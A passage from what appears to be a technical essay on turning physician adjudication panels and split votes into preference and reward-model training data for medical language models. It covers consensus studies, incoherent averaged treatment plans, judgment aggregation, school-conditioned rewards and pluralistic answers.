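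The three technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. Each saw the current votes and any earlier reasons, classified the window again, and cited at least one of 36 rules based on the standard scoring manual. After one turn each, they agreed on 63% of the disputed windows, and 1,667 remained unresolved.

The researchers used logistic regression to look for what predicted that a case would stay unresolved. The strongest predictors were disagreements about what the recording contained, especially slow brain waves. But this is partly circular, because technologists who choose different sleep stages have to cite different rules, which mention different features.

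Other predictors are more informative. A dispute was more likely to remain unresolved if the technologists had different levels of experience (odds ratio of about 1.8) or if only some had used a frequency filter, which changes how the signal looks on screen (about 2.3). Using the same display settings might resolve some of the filter disputes. The odds were also about 1.7 times as high when the signal changed a lot within the 30-second window. Such a window may contain two stages, although the form allows only one.

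The screen displayed how many technologists had chosen each stage, so the 63% does not measure persuasion by evidence alone. Some of the other 37% might have been resolved with more turns, because each technologist had only one and the first could not respond to reasons that the others gave later.

Schaekermann and colleagues paid each technologist $112.50 for about three hours of work, including the first scoring. The work averaged roughly nine seconds per judgment. Physicians comparing two long answers would need much longer.

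### Is a consensus closer to the truth?

The majority votes of Krause and colleagues' specialists were closer to the panel's final grades than their individual grades were, but this can't show that the final grades were right. One test is whether a second panel would reach the same consensus. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists judge each of 1,100 chest X-rays. The panels discussed disagreements anonymously and resolved 88% of them within two rounds.

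The table shows how well the two panels agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Finding | Majority votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion clearly helped with fractures, which radiologists often overlook but recognize once someone points them out. Counting a fracture whenever any of the three radiologists reported one worked just as well (alpha of 0.75) without any discussion. For half of the findings, agreement between the panels didn't improve. On one X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, the panels discussed their disagreements and reached opposite conclusions.

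Panels can agree and still be wrong. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) checked panels against laboratory results in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, using chest X-rays from 50 patients with confirmed lung cancer and 50 people without it. A panel of three that discussed its judgments found 60.4% of the cancers, a majority vote of seven experts found 68.8%, and a latent class model similar to Dawid and Skene's method found 72.6%.

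The comparison is a limited test of discussion because it included only one panel of three, all from the same hospital. Majority voting found 65.3% of the cancers, averaged over every possible trio of the ten experts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that discussion brings experts closer to the truth. Eight of the cancers were invisible on the X-rays, so no procedure could reliably have found them from the images.

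Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) conclude in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that if labels don't meet the standard for a reference, researchers should report "agreement" with them and drop words such as "accuracy". This applies even more to a choice between two defensible treatments, where there may be no correct label for a panel to find.

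A panel can also agree on a label that is of little use in practice. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, observed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against experts' labels, but none met expectations when the managers tried them out. The labels captured the experts' conclusions ("know-what") but not how they deal with uncertainty in daily work ("know-how"). For an earache, know-how might include phoning the parent the next morning, which a panel cannot record if it only chooses between two finished answers.

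### A record that keeps the disagreement

*Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann et al., 2019) gives an example of a structured record in which one technologist classifies a window as wakefulness and another as light sleep. The first cites a rule that requires eye blinks and the absence of a brain rhythm called alpha. She marks the missing rhythm as certain and the blinks as "likely". The second also reports that alpha has mostly disappeared, but doesn't mention blinks. The panel can see from this record that it should look for blinks, which it couldn't have learned from the two votes alone.

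For preference pairs, a useful record would contain:

- each physician's vote and written reason before discussion, under a code instead of a name, and whether she finds each answer acceptable
- any fact missing from the question that would change her vote
- what she would do next with a real patient
- each physician's vote and reason after discussion, and what changed her mind
- the panel's verdict: resolved, unresolved or badly posed

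The panel should call a case resolved only if it can name something checkable that settled the disagreement, such as a wrong dose or a current guideline. A case is unresolved if the physicians have the same facts and still disagree, or if they changed their votes without a new fact or argument. A case is badly posed if the choice depends on a missing fact or if neither answer is acceptable. The panel can choose among these verdicts by running the tests in the order given earlier, from a second reading to a check of accepted practice.

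Written reasons are also useful for training people. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) report that eye-care workers understood the correct diagnoses better when they could read the experts' discussions as well as see their own mistakes.

### From verdict to training target

In these five invented cases, five physicians vote on two answers, discuss them and vote again:

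| Question | First vote | Final vote | What the record contains | Verdict | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can a toddler take? | 3–2 for A | 5–0 for B | A gives ten times the safe dose | Resolved | 1 for B |
| Should a healthy 78-year-old start a statin? | 3–2 for starting | 3–2 against | One physician had read the age as 58; the others interpret the evidence differently | Unresolved | 0.6 against starting |
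| Should a man have surgery for a torn shoulder tendon? | 3–2 for physical therapy | 5–0 for surgery | Three physicians wrote "I defer to the surgeon" | Unresolved | 0.6 for physical therapy |
| Which acne drug should a woman take? | 3–2 for A | 3–2 for A | Nobody knows whether she is pregnant | Badly posed | None until the question is complete |
| What should I do about sudden, crushing chest pain? | 3–2 for B | 5–0 against both | Neither answer says to call an ambulance | Badly posed | None for this pair |

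In the first case, a majority-vote label would have taught the model to prefer a tenfold overdose. In the statin case, the developer corrects the misread age and then calculates a soft label from the votes. In the shoulder case, the physicians gave no medical reason for changing sides, so the developer uses their independent first votes instead of the apparent consensus. More votes from outside the panel would improve the estimates in both the statin and shoulder cases.

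The badly posed cases can still produce training data. The developer writes two versions of the acne question, one for a pregnant woman and one for a woman who isn't, and collects votes on each. For the original question, the developer can add an answer that asks about pregnancy and have physicians compare it with the other two. For the chest pain case, the panel writes an answer that says to call an ambulance. Pairing it with each of the old answers produces two preference pairs, each with a target of 1 for the new answer.

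A target of 1 is right only if the panel never makes mistakes. To test this, the developer can send a random tenth of the resolved cases to a second panel. Suppose the two panels choose the same answer on about 90% of them. If both have the same error rate and make mistakes independently, each is right about 95% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is 0.905. A target of 0.95 is then more accurate. If the panels tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower.

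### Choosing cases for a limited panel

ClinAlign has roughly 3,150 pairs with split votes. If each physician needed half an hour per pair, about what ProMedical's physicians spent on an item, one round with three physicians would take around 4,700 hours. The developer therefore has to choose, and could rank disputes by

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{chance of changing the label} \times \text{harm from a wrong label}}{\text{panel time}}$$

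A small pilot can estimate the chance that a panel will change a label. Suppose panels in the pilot changed 40% of labels in disputes about doses and 10% in disputes about surgery. If the developer rates the harm at 9 and 6 out of 10, and the discussions take 10 and 30 minutes, the priorities (chance times harm, divided by minutes) are 0.36 and 0.02. The panel should see the dose disputes first. For most of the surgery disputes, the time is better spent collecting more independent votes.

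If a dataset has only one vote per pair, the developer doesn't know which pairs are disputed. RE-WORK's *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* describes the task of identifying cases on which experts are likely to disagree. Predicting disagreement has worked better on retinal images than on HealthBench's text, so for text it is safer to start by collecting several votes per pair on a random sample.

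Reviewing only disputed cases leaves shared mistakes in place. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, researchers accepted the severity grade of an unreviewed photograph if the human grader and the algorithm agreed on it, so when both made the same mistake, the wrong grade became the reference. Reviewing only the cases where a model disagrees with physicians also makes the model look better, because a review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

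The developer should reserve part of the panel's time for randomly chosen unanimous pairs. If the panel reviews 50 of them and overturns none, it would probably overturn fewer than 6% of all unanimous labels. The developer should also record how each case was selected, because a panel that sees mostly dose disputes will overturn a far larger share of labels than it would across the whole dataset.

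## When averaging clinical schools produces a plan nobody supports

An adjudication panel may leave a dispute unresolved because its members follow different clinical schools. If each school has a complete plan for the patient, averaging their judgments can produce a plan that mixes parts of each. The mixture is sometimes a reasonable compromise, but it can also be more dangerous than any of the original plans, and then every physician who contributed a vote would reject it.

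### Fluids or vasopressors in septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Physicians can raise the pressure with intravenous fluid or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. One school gives plenty of fluid first, to restore blood flow to the organs, and adds vasopressors if the pressure stays low. The other starts vasopressors early and limits fluid, because excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

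Current guidelines differ on the first dose of fluid. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international guideline, suggests at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 2.1 liters for a 70 kg person. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine co-funded that guideline, but its own suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg. Prescott and colleagues argue that most patients with low blood pressure and poor circulation benefit from at least 30 mL/kg, and that harm generally occurs at much larger volumes, such as 50 mL/kg or more. They acknowledge that the evidence for 30 mL/kg is observational.

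If circulation is still poor after that, they suggest either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Four trials with 3,320 patients found no difference in deaths between the two approaches (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

A few months after the guideline came out, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) published a trial comparing the two schools' strategies earlier in treatment. They randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients who still had low blood pressure after at least a liter of fluid to a fluids group or a vasopressor group. In the first hour, the fluids group received a median of another 1,000 mL of fluid, and the vasopressor group received 185 mL. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of the hospital. Fluid on the lungs was more common in the fluids group (5.0% against 0.6%), but physicians knew which treatment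 each patient had received, and this may have affected what they reported. Deaths by day 90 were slightly more common in the vasopressor group (16.4% against 14.4%), but the confidence interval ran from 15% fewer deaths to 54% more.

Clinicians who commented on the trial by Peake and colleagues for a McMaster University website still disagreed. An infectious disease specialist thought the debate could be put aside, but an intensive care specialist pointed to the extra deaths and concluded that early fluid might still give patients a substantially better chance of survival.

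### When to start mammograms, and how often

The dispute over breast screening is partly about evidence and partly about values, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death. In *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo biennial mammography*, the American College of Physicians advises women in their forties to discuss screening with their doctors, arguing that the harms at that age may outweigh the uncertain benefits. These harms include false alarms and overdiagnosis, finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. A woman screened every year has a 50% to 60% chance of a false alarm within ten years, according to *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women*, a summary from the Boston hospital BIDMC.

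In *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines May Cost Lives*, the American College of Radiology urges women to start yearly screening at 40. It expects the internists' advice to contribute to thousands of additional deaths a year and to more extensive surgery for cancers found late.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts, recommends something in between. Since 2024 it has advised screening every two years from age 40 because of rising cancer rates in younger women and new modeling of benefits and harms, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP breast cancer screening recommendations*.

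Trials don't settle how often to screen for breast cancer. In an earlier round of the dispute, the radiologists said no randomized trial had tested the claim that screening every two years prevents as many deaths as screening every year (AuntMinnie, *ACR, SBI rebuff new breast cancer screening guidelines*).

### Three drugs, each with a majority

Combining plans one part at a time can produce a plan that contradicts all of them. In an invented example, a patient has an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and has just received a stent, a small tube that holds a heart artery open. Three equally large schools each prescribe a different pair of the same three blood-thinning drugs, and all of them reject taking the three together because of the risk of bleeding. Two schools support each drug, so a separate majority vote on each one produces the three-drug plan that every school rejects.

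| | Aspirin | Clopidogrel | Apixaban | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| School 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| School 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

A majority vote on each drug prescribes all three, although every physician voted against that combination.

Real cardiologists aren't divided in this way. For most such patients, guidelines favor clopidogrel with apixaban or a similar drug, adding aspirin only for the first days or weeks after the stent. Doctors therefore do use the three-drug plan, but continuing it for months would carry a higher risk of bleeding than any of the three schools accepts.

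List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the "discursive dilemma". Majority votes on connected yes-or-no questions can produce contradictory answers even if each voter is consistent, much as majority votes on rankings can produce cycles. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it meets a few basic conditions, which include giving every voter the same influence and deciding each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

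The contradiction can arise only with at least three connected judgments. If the dangerous combination were just two drugs and a majority voted for each, at least one physician would have voted for both. Three majorities need not have any physician in common, so three drugs can each win a majority even if no physician voted for all three. Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for each drug would prevent the three-drug plan, but in this example no drug would pass, and the patient would go home with a new stent and no blood thinner.

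A rubric can reproduce the problem during training. Suppose physicians approve each criterion by majority vote, and the rubric gives one point for each drug. The three-drug plan scores 3, and each school's own plan scores 2. Adding a one-point criterion for not combining all three drugs only raises the schools' plans to a tie at 3. The developer would have to notice that the drugs interact, then give that criterion more weight or make it a veto, as ProMedical does for safety violations.

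*Collective Wisdom*, an essay on judgment aggregation, argues that an expert panel's judgments need to be coherent as well as accurate. A rubric that checks each drug separately can measure accuracy but not coherence.

### Scoring the steps separately

Average scores can create the same kind of contradiction with only two schools. Suppose half of the physicians treating a patient in septic shock prefer fluids first and half prefer vasopressors first. The fluids-first physicians mainly want to avoid vasopressors, which usually require a bed in intensive care. The others mainly want to avoid excess fluid. They score each step separately from 0 to 1:

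| Step | Fluids-first physicians | Vasopressors-first physicians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give another liter of fluid | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Give no more fluid for now | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Start a vasopressor now | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wait before starting a vasopressor | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each school's own plan has a total of 1.0. The plan with the highest total, 1.4, is to give no more fluid and wait before starting a vasopressor. This plan does nothing to raise the patient's dangerously low blood pressure.

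A physician who carefully scores one step in isolation tends to assume the rest of her own plan. Holding back fluid makes sense if a vasopressor is about to raise blood pressure, and delaying a vasopressor makes sense if fluid is running. Adding up separate scores ignores how the steps depend on each other.

### When the compromise has the best average

Scoring whole plans removes this error, but a plan that is nobody's first choice can still get the highest average. Suppose two schools of equal size each score their own plan 1, the rival plan 0 and a compromise 0.6. The compromise wins with an average of 0.6, while each school's own plan averages 0.5.

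The larger school's plan has an average score equal to that school's share of physicians, so the compromise has the highest average unless that share exceeds 60%. With a 55–45 split, a reward model that averages scores would favor the compromise, even though a majority of physicians prefer the larger school's plan.

If physicians cast either-or votes and the schools are of equal size, each of the three plans wins half of its comparisons, so all three tie under the Borda count. The compromise wins only when the averaging includes how much physicians like each plan, for example when a developer averages the scores from annotator-specific heads.

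The score of 0.6 might mean that physicians would accept the compromise with some reservations. But if no physician has ever judged the compromise, the score is only the reward model's estimate based on similar answers. A compromise shares words and treatments with both schools' plans, so the model can predict a moderately high score for each school even if the physicians would have given it 0.

### Averaged numbers and blended models

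A developer who asks physicians for a number may store only the mean of their answers. If half are radiologists who start breast cancer screening at 40 and repeat it yearly, and half are internists who start at 50 and repeat it every two years, the averages are a starting age of 45 and an interval of 18 months. Neither group recommends that schedule. It also omits the internists' advice that each woman in her forties decide with her doctor whether to be screened, because that advice isn't a number.

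Averaging can also happen after training, as when a developer trains one language model on each sepsis school's answers and then averages the models' next-word probabilities. The resulting model may combine "no more fluid" from one school with "wait before starting a vasopressor" from the other. If it made each choice independently with even odds, half of its answers would mix the schools, and a quarter would recommend neither treatment.

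In practice, this should happen less often, because each word's probability depends on the words before it. After "no more fluid", even the fluids-first model might continue the answer with a vasopressor. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer would avoid the mixing, but the patient's treatment would then depend on chance.

Some developers average the models' parameters instead. The averaged model may not behave like a mixture of the two schools, so they have to test it to find out what it recommends.

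### Sound compromises and incoherent ones

A compromise is more likely to be safe if the treatment's effect changes gradually between the two positions. Prescott and colleagues suggest either a higher or lower oxygen target for patients whose lungs are failing because of sepsis. Most of the trials behind this advice used a blood oxygen level of about 90% to 93% as the lower target and at least 96% as the higher one. There is no obvious reason to expect a target between them, such as 94.5%, to be worse than both.

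A compromise sometimes satisfies both sides as written. A first dose of exactly 30 mL/kg meets both the international guideline's "at least 30" and the European society's "up to 30", although the two would disagree about a patient who needs more or less.

If half of physicians give a full dose of a blood thinner and half give none, averaging their choices produces a half dose, which may cause bleeding without reliably preventing clots.

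Mixing the parts of two plans can also work. The Task Force's schedule combines the radiologists' starting age with the internists' interval, and has its own modeling and reasoning to support it. The opposite combination, yearly screening from 50, is harder to defend. In AuntMinnie's *USPSTF finalizes breast cancer screening recommendations*, the radiologist Wendie Berg argues that yearly screening is particularly important before menopause, but starting at 50 would miss most of those years. Screening every year would also cause the frequent false alarms that the internists want to avoid. Through age 74, a woman would have 25 mammograms on this schedule, compared with 18 on the Task Force's and 13 on the internists'.

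A compromise therefore needs its own justification. Peake and colleagues' trial found similar outcomes for two complete strategies, but it didn't test every mixture of their steps. A moderate amount of fluid with an early vasopressor may well be reasonable, and Prescott and colleagues allow both treatments at once for unstable patients. Withholding both fluid and vasopressors also combines parts of the two strategies, but the trial doesn't support it.

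### Put the compromise to a vote

Physicians can reject an incoherent plan only if they see it. For the patient with the stent, the developer should therefore ask them to compare four complete plans: the three pairs of drugs and all three drugs together. Every school prefers any pair to the three-drug plan, so that plan loses each of its comparisons 3–0. The votes may not produce a winner among the pairs, but the reward model learns that the three-drug plan is the worst.

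The same applies to average scores. Suppose the two sepsis schools read the plan that gives neither treatment and score it 0. Its average drops to 0, while each school's plan still averages 0.5. If they read a better compromise and score it 0.6, that score is real evidence in its favor. Choosing one school's plan by coin toss is a useful benchmark. With equal schools, it would also average 0.5, so a compromise that scores below 0.5 is worse than the coin toss.

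The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of choices. Three yes-or-no choices make 8 plans, and ten make 1,024, which is more than any panel can compare. The developer can instead have the panel compare only each school's plan and the mixtures that the language model actually writes, then repeat the comparison after training, when the model may write new mixtures.

Asking physicians whether each plan is acceptable, instead of only which is best, would show how many acceptable plans are left out when only the winner is recorded. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this outside medicine in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 questions about local issues, with three people and three answers per question. On 79% of questions, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers. The answer in the third position had the most support on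 only 14 questions, but a majority accepted it on 73.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had more than one majority-approved answer. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but this figure can't show that each accepted answer reflects a coherent point of view.

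### Keep the schools separate in training

The simplest remedy is to ask physicians which school or guideline they followed for each vote, with "none" as an option, and to record the guideline's year. This takes a few seconds per vote. But physicians may choose an answer for other reasons and name a guideline afterward, and some combine several approaches.

With this record, the developer can train a school-conditioned reward model, which takes the school $s$ as an extra input and scores each answer separately for each school, $r_s(x,a)$. During language-model training, the prompt names a school and the developer uses only that school's score. A hospital that follows the international sepsis guideline can then ask for answers consistent with it.

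If the dataset doesn't record schools, the developer can look for clusters of physicians who vote alike, or train a mixture model that estimates the schools and their scores together:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_s \pi_s\, \sigma\big(r_s(x,a) - r_s(x,b)\big)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the share of physicians in school $s$. The model also estimates which school each physician belongs to from how well each school's scores predict her votes. As with clusters, this estimation works poorly when most physicians have cast only one vote on a topic.

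Separate scores help only if the developer keeps them separate to the end. Averaging them before language-model training brings back the compromise, with its score of 0.6. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods for diverse preferences that Chua and colleagues cite, aims to protect the least satisfied group. A rule with that aim also chooses the compromise, because each school's plan scores 0 with the other school, while the compromise scores 0.6 with both. It would do so even if 99% of physicians belonged to one school.

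Scoring each school separately also requires a lot of data. A physician's school on sepsis is a poor guide to her views on mammograms, so the developer needs enough votes for each school on each topic. If one in 500 of ClinAlign's 7,034 pairs concerned septic shock, there would be only 14 pairs and 42 votes to divide between the schools. School-specific scores are therefore practical only for a few important, well-documented disputes, and a shared model has to cover the rest.

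The developer can also require that physicians from at least one school would accept the whole of any recommended plan. This rules out the three-drug combination and the sepsis plan that gives neither treatment. The check should cover the language model's finished answers as well as the reward model's scores because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model can combine preferences in a desirable way and still produce a language model that doesn't.

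However, a strict check blocks good combinations that no school has proposed yet. If the dataset contained only the radiologists' and internists' schools, the check could reject the Task Force's schedule. The developer can let a panel approve such a plan as a new option, as long as the panel judges the whole plan and gives a reason for combining the parts.

### Keep discredited schools out

Physicians who share an outdated belief also vote consistently, so a mixture model can learn their views as easily as those of a respectable school. A language model trained on the outdated group's scores would then recommend a harmful treatment coherently and persuasively, so requiring coherent plans wouldn't prevent the harm.

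Prescott and colleagues recommend against starch solutions for sepsis and rate the evidence as high-certainty. Some physicians may still prefer starches to ordinary fluids, and their plans could be consistent. The developer should still leave votes for starches out of the school-specific rewards, or keep them only as examples of answers to avoid.

But a strong recommendation isn't enough reason to exclude a school that disagrees with it. The same guideline strongly recommends antibiotics for septic shock, ideally within an hour, although the Society of Critical Care Medicine's online list of the recommendations, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), gives the certainty of the evidence as very low. A physician who waits longer may be making a mistake, but the developer should look at her reasons before discarding her vote.

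Low support alone doesn't justify dropping a school either, even though Pennsylvania's two-schools rule requires a considerable number of supporters. SCCM also reports how often the guideline's panelists use methylene blue, a drug that may raise blood pressure when other treatments for septic shock have failed. Only about 7.5% usually or almost always use it, and 69% never or almost never do. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against the drug. A developer who dropped every school with less than 10% support would discard the votes for methylene blue along with those for starches, although only starches have high-certainty evidence against them.

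## What the model should say when physicians are split

A reward model can predict exactly how physicians divide, and a language model trained with it can still give every patient the same confident answer. In the survey of 20 physicians about the earache, waiting received 70% of the votes, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. If training only raises the average score, the language model that scores highest recommends waiting every time.

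Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the same thing happens when the split is 51 to 49, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Cautious scoring doesn't help, because it only changes which single answer wins.

### What the drift penalty preserves

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model can keep the losing answer in use, but the result also depends on which answer the original model favored. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best probability for answer $y$ is

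$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability and $r(y)$ is the score. If the model can write only the two earache answers, it ends up recommending waiting this often:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Original model recommends waiting 50% of the time | Original model recommends waiting 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
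| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty for departing from the original model keeps both answers in use, but it also preserves that model's preference between them, which isn't based on physicians' judgments. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that even a weak penalty keeps an answer's probability above zero if the original model could write it, but a probability of 0.02% barely represents the physicians who chose antibiotics. Developers also have a reason to keep the penalty weak. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy in training.

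Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y)$, which is larger for less likely answers. The probabilities that maximize expected reward plus this bonus are proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so the model recommends waiting 70% of the time, whatever probabilities it started with. In tests on two small language models, an adapted version of this method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

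This changes how often each answer appears but not what any one answer contains, so no parent would learn that physicians disagree. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains models to vary their answers when given the same prompt several times, but a parent usually reads only one. To tell parents about the disagreement, the developer has to include candidate answers that describe both plans and reward those answers.

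### When several answers are acceptable

Labeling a single answer as the winner can remove good alternatives before training starts. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence date. One answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Keeping only the more popular date in a dataset marks the other as a mistake.

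The researchers based their questions on Malaysian online discussions and had three language models write the answers. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They accepted more than one answer in 70% of the 321 sets of judgments.

Chance could account for both the study's 79% figure and a stricter count. All three participants accepted at least two answers on 21.5% of questions, but random acceptance at the same overall rate would give about 18%. Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner changed which answer position looked most popular. But two or more answers tied for first on 44 of the 107 questions, so the tie-breaking rule may explain much of that change.

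The written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer. Two also accepted an answer about national identity because it explained the tension between the national language and office norms. The study shows what a label leaves out, but it didn't train a reward model, so it doesn't show how a trained model would behave.

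Nearly all of the 20 physicians would accept either plan for the earache, so a single label would also leave out an acceptable plan here.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent more than one view. The first is Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. The model presents every reasonable answer, meaning one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or with support from a significant share of people. For the earache, it would describe both waiting and antibiotics, but leave out giving the child a sibling's leftover pills.

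Under steerable pluralism, the model adapts its answer to a stated perspective. If the parent writes that she wants to avoid side effects unless treatment is clearly necessary, the model recommends waiting. This helps when the parent knows what she wants, but she may not know there is a choice to make. The developer also has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, since a parent could ask for advice from a discredited school of medicine.

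A model that always recommends waiting would also satisfy this parent, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model adapted. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem in one area of organizational decisions, where models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's values. The developer should also test the model with a parent whose main goal is to shorten the pain.

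Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of physicians would wait and 30% would start antibiotics, the model would randomly tell 70% of parents to wait and 30% to start antibiotics. This is hard to defend as medical advice. If one plan is better for each child, and the physicians' votes imply a 70% chance that it is waiting, always recommending waiting would be right 70% of the time. Choosing at random in proportion to the votes would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the better plan instead depends on what the parent values, a random choice ignores those values.

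A model that matches the proportions of physicians' answers also reproduces their mistakes. If 5% of physicians would choose a dangerous dose, the model would choose it for one patient in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful answers can appear this way, and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable ones.

A model that describes both plans avoids giving every patient the same advice, and it doesn't leave the choice to chance as random answers do. Someone could still defend random answers by arguing that patients already depend on which doctor they happen to see, and that giving everyone the majority's advice exposes them all to the same error, but describing both plans also avoids that shared exposure.

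Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey. A medical developer could use it to predict how a physician panel would vote. Preference training seems to make models worse at this. On questions from international opinion surveys, one Llama 2 model's distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before training to 0.53 after, where 0 means identical proportions. The distance rose for nearly all the models they tested, though none of the questions were medical.

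Presenting the reasonable options may not require a complicated system. *VITAL* (2025), a health benchmark for all three forms of pluralism, compared ordinary prompting with Modular Pluralism, which combines the output of several models that represent different communities. Prompting consistently covered more of the relevant values. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long answers often include a few perspectives, so ordinary training may already allow some of this.

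### Match the answer to the cause

Listing the options is the right response to only some splits. The best response depends on why the physicians disagreed:

| Cause of the split | Patient's question | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Which acne drug should I take? | Ask whether she is pregnant or could become pregnant |
| Different values or unsettled evidence | Should I start a statin at 78? | Explain both choices and which priorities favor each |
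| Something only an examination can settle | Is this growth on my skin harmless? | Refer the patient to a dermatologist and say how soon |
| Error | How much ibuprofen can my toddler take? | Give the correct dose without mentioning the split |

The model should ask a question before giving advice only if the answer could change the advice and the patient can safely wait. If someone reports sudden, crushing chest pain, the model should tell them to call an ambulance before it says anything else.

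When the model refers someone to a doctor, it should say why and how soon, as in "Have a dermatologist look at this within two weeks, because a photograph can't rule out melanoma." "See a doctor" alone adds little for a parent who has already decided to see one.

Which row applies depends on the cause of the disagreement, which can't be determined from the vote split alone. The developer can instead train the model on cases for which an adjudication panel has recorded the cause. For new cases, the model needs some way to estimate whether physicians would disagree.

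### Predict which cases need a second opinion

In a study of 280 patients referred for a second opinion, the final diagnosis differed significantly from the referring clinician's in 21% of cases. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) cites this study and describes models trained to find photographs of the retina on which doctors would disagree about the severity of diabetic eye disease.

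One approach is to train a classifier to predict the share of doctors who would give each grade, then calculate how likely two doctors are to disagree:

$$U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted share for grade $k$. A 50–50 prediction gives 0.5, and a unanimous one gives 0. The alternative is to train a model on the disagreement itself.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the direct approach has an advantage when doctors have information that the model isn't given. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor who reads the first history grades the disease as mild, and every doctor who reads the second grades it as moderate, so doctors never disagree about either patient. But a classifier given only the photograph predicts 50% for each grade, which implies a 50% chance that two doctors disagree. A model trained directly on disagreement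 correctly predicts that they will agree.

In practice, the direct model had a small advantage, with an AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.766 for the best classifier. The models also had to predict when the majority of individual grades would differ from a panel's agreed grade on a separate set of photographs. The best direct model scored 0.810 and the best classifier 0.790. When the researchers ranked these photographs by how far individual grades were likely to be from the panel's, the direct models did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers about as well as one based on four.

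A clinic could send as many of the highest-ranked photographs to a second doctor as its staff can read. The ranking wouldn't show why the doctors disagree, and it could miss cases where they all make the same mistake. It also might not work for written questions, because the attempt to predict disagreement from HealthBench's text did little better than guessing.

### List the possible diagnoses

When a diagnosis is uncertain, a model can give a set of possibilities instead of one. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how large that set should be. The developer takes cases with known labels that the classifier didn't train on, and finds a probability threshold that the correct label meets in, say, 90% of them. For a new patient, the set contains every condition whose predicted probability meets the threshold. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, the set will contain the correct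 label at least 90% of the time on average. This percentage is called the set's coverage.

The guarantee applies to whichever label the developer treated as correct. For the growth that six dermatologists examined, the voted label was hemangioma. A set containing only hemangioma therefore counts as correct, even though five of the six had listed melanoma.

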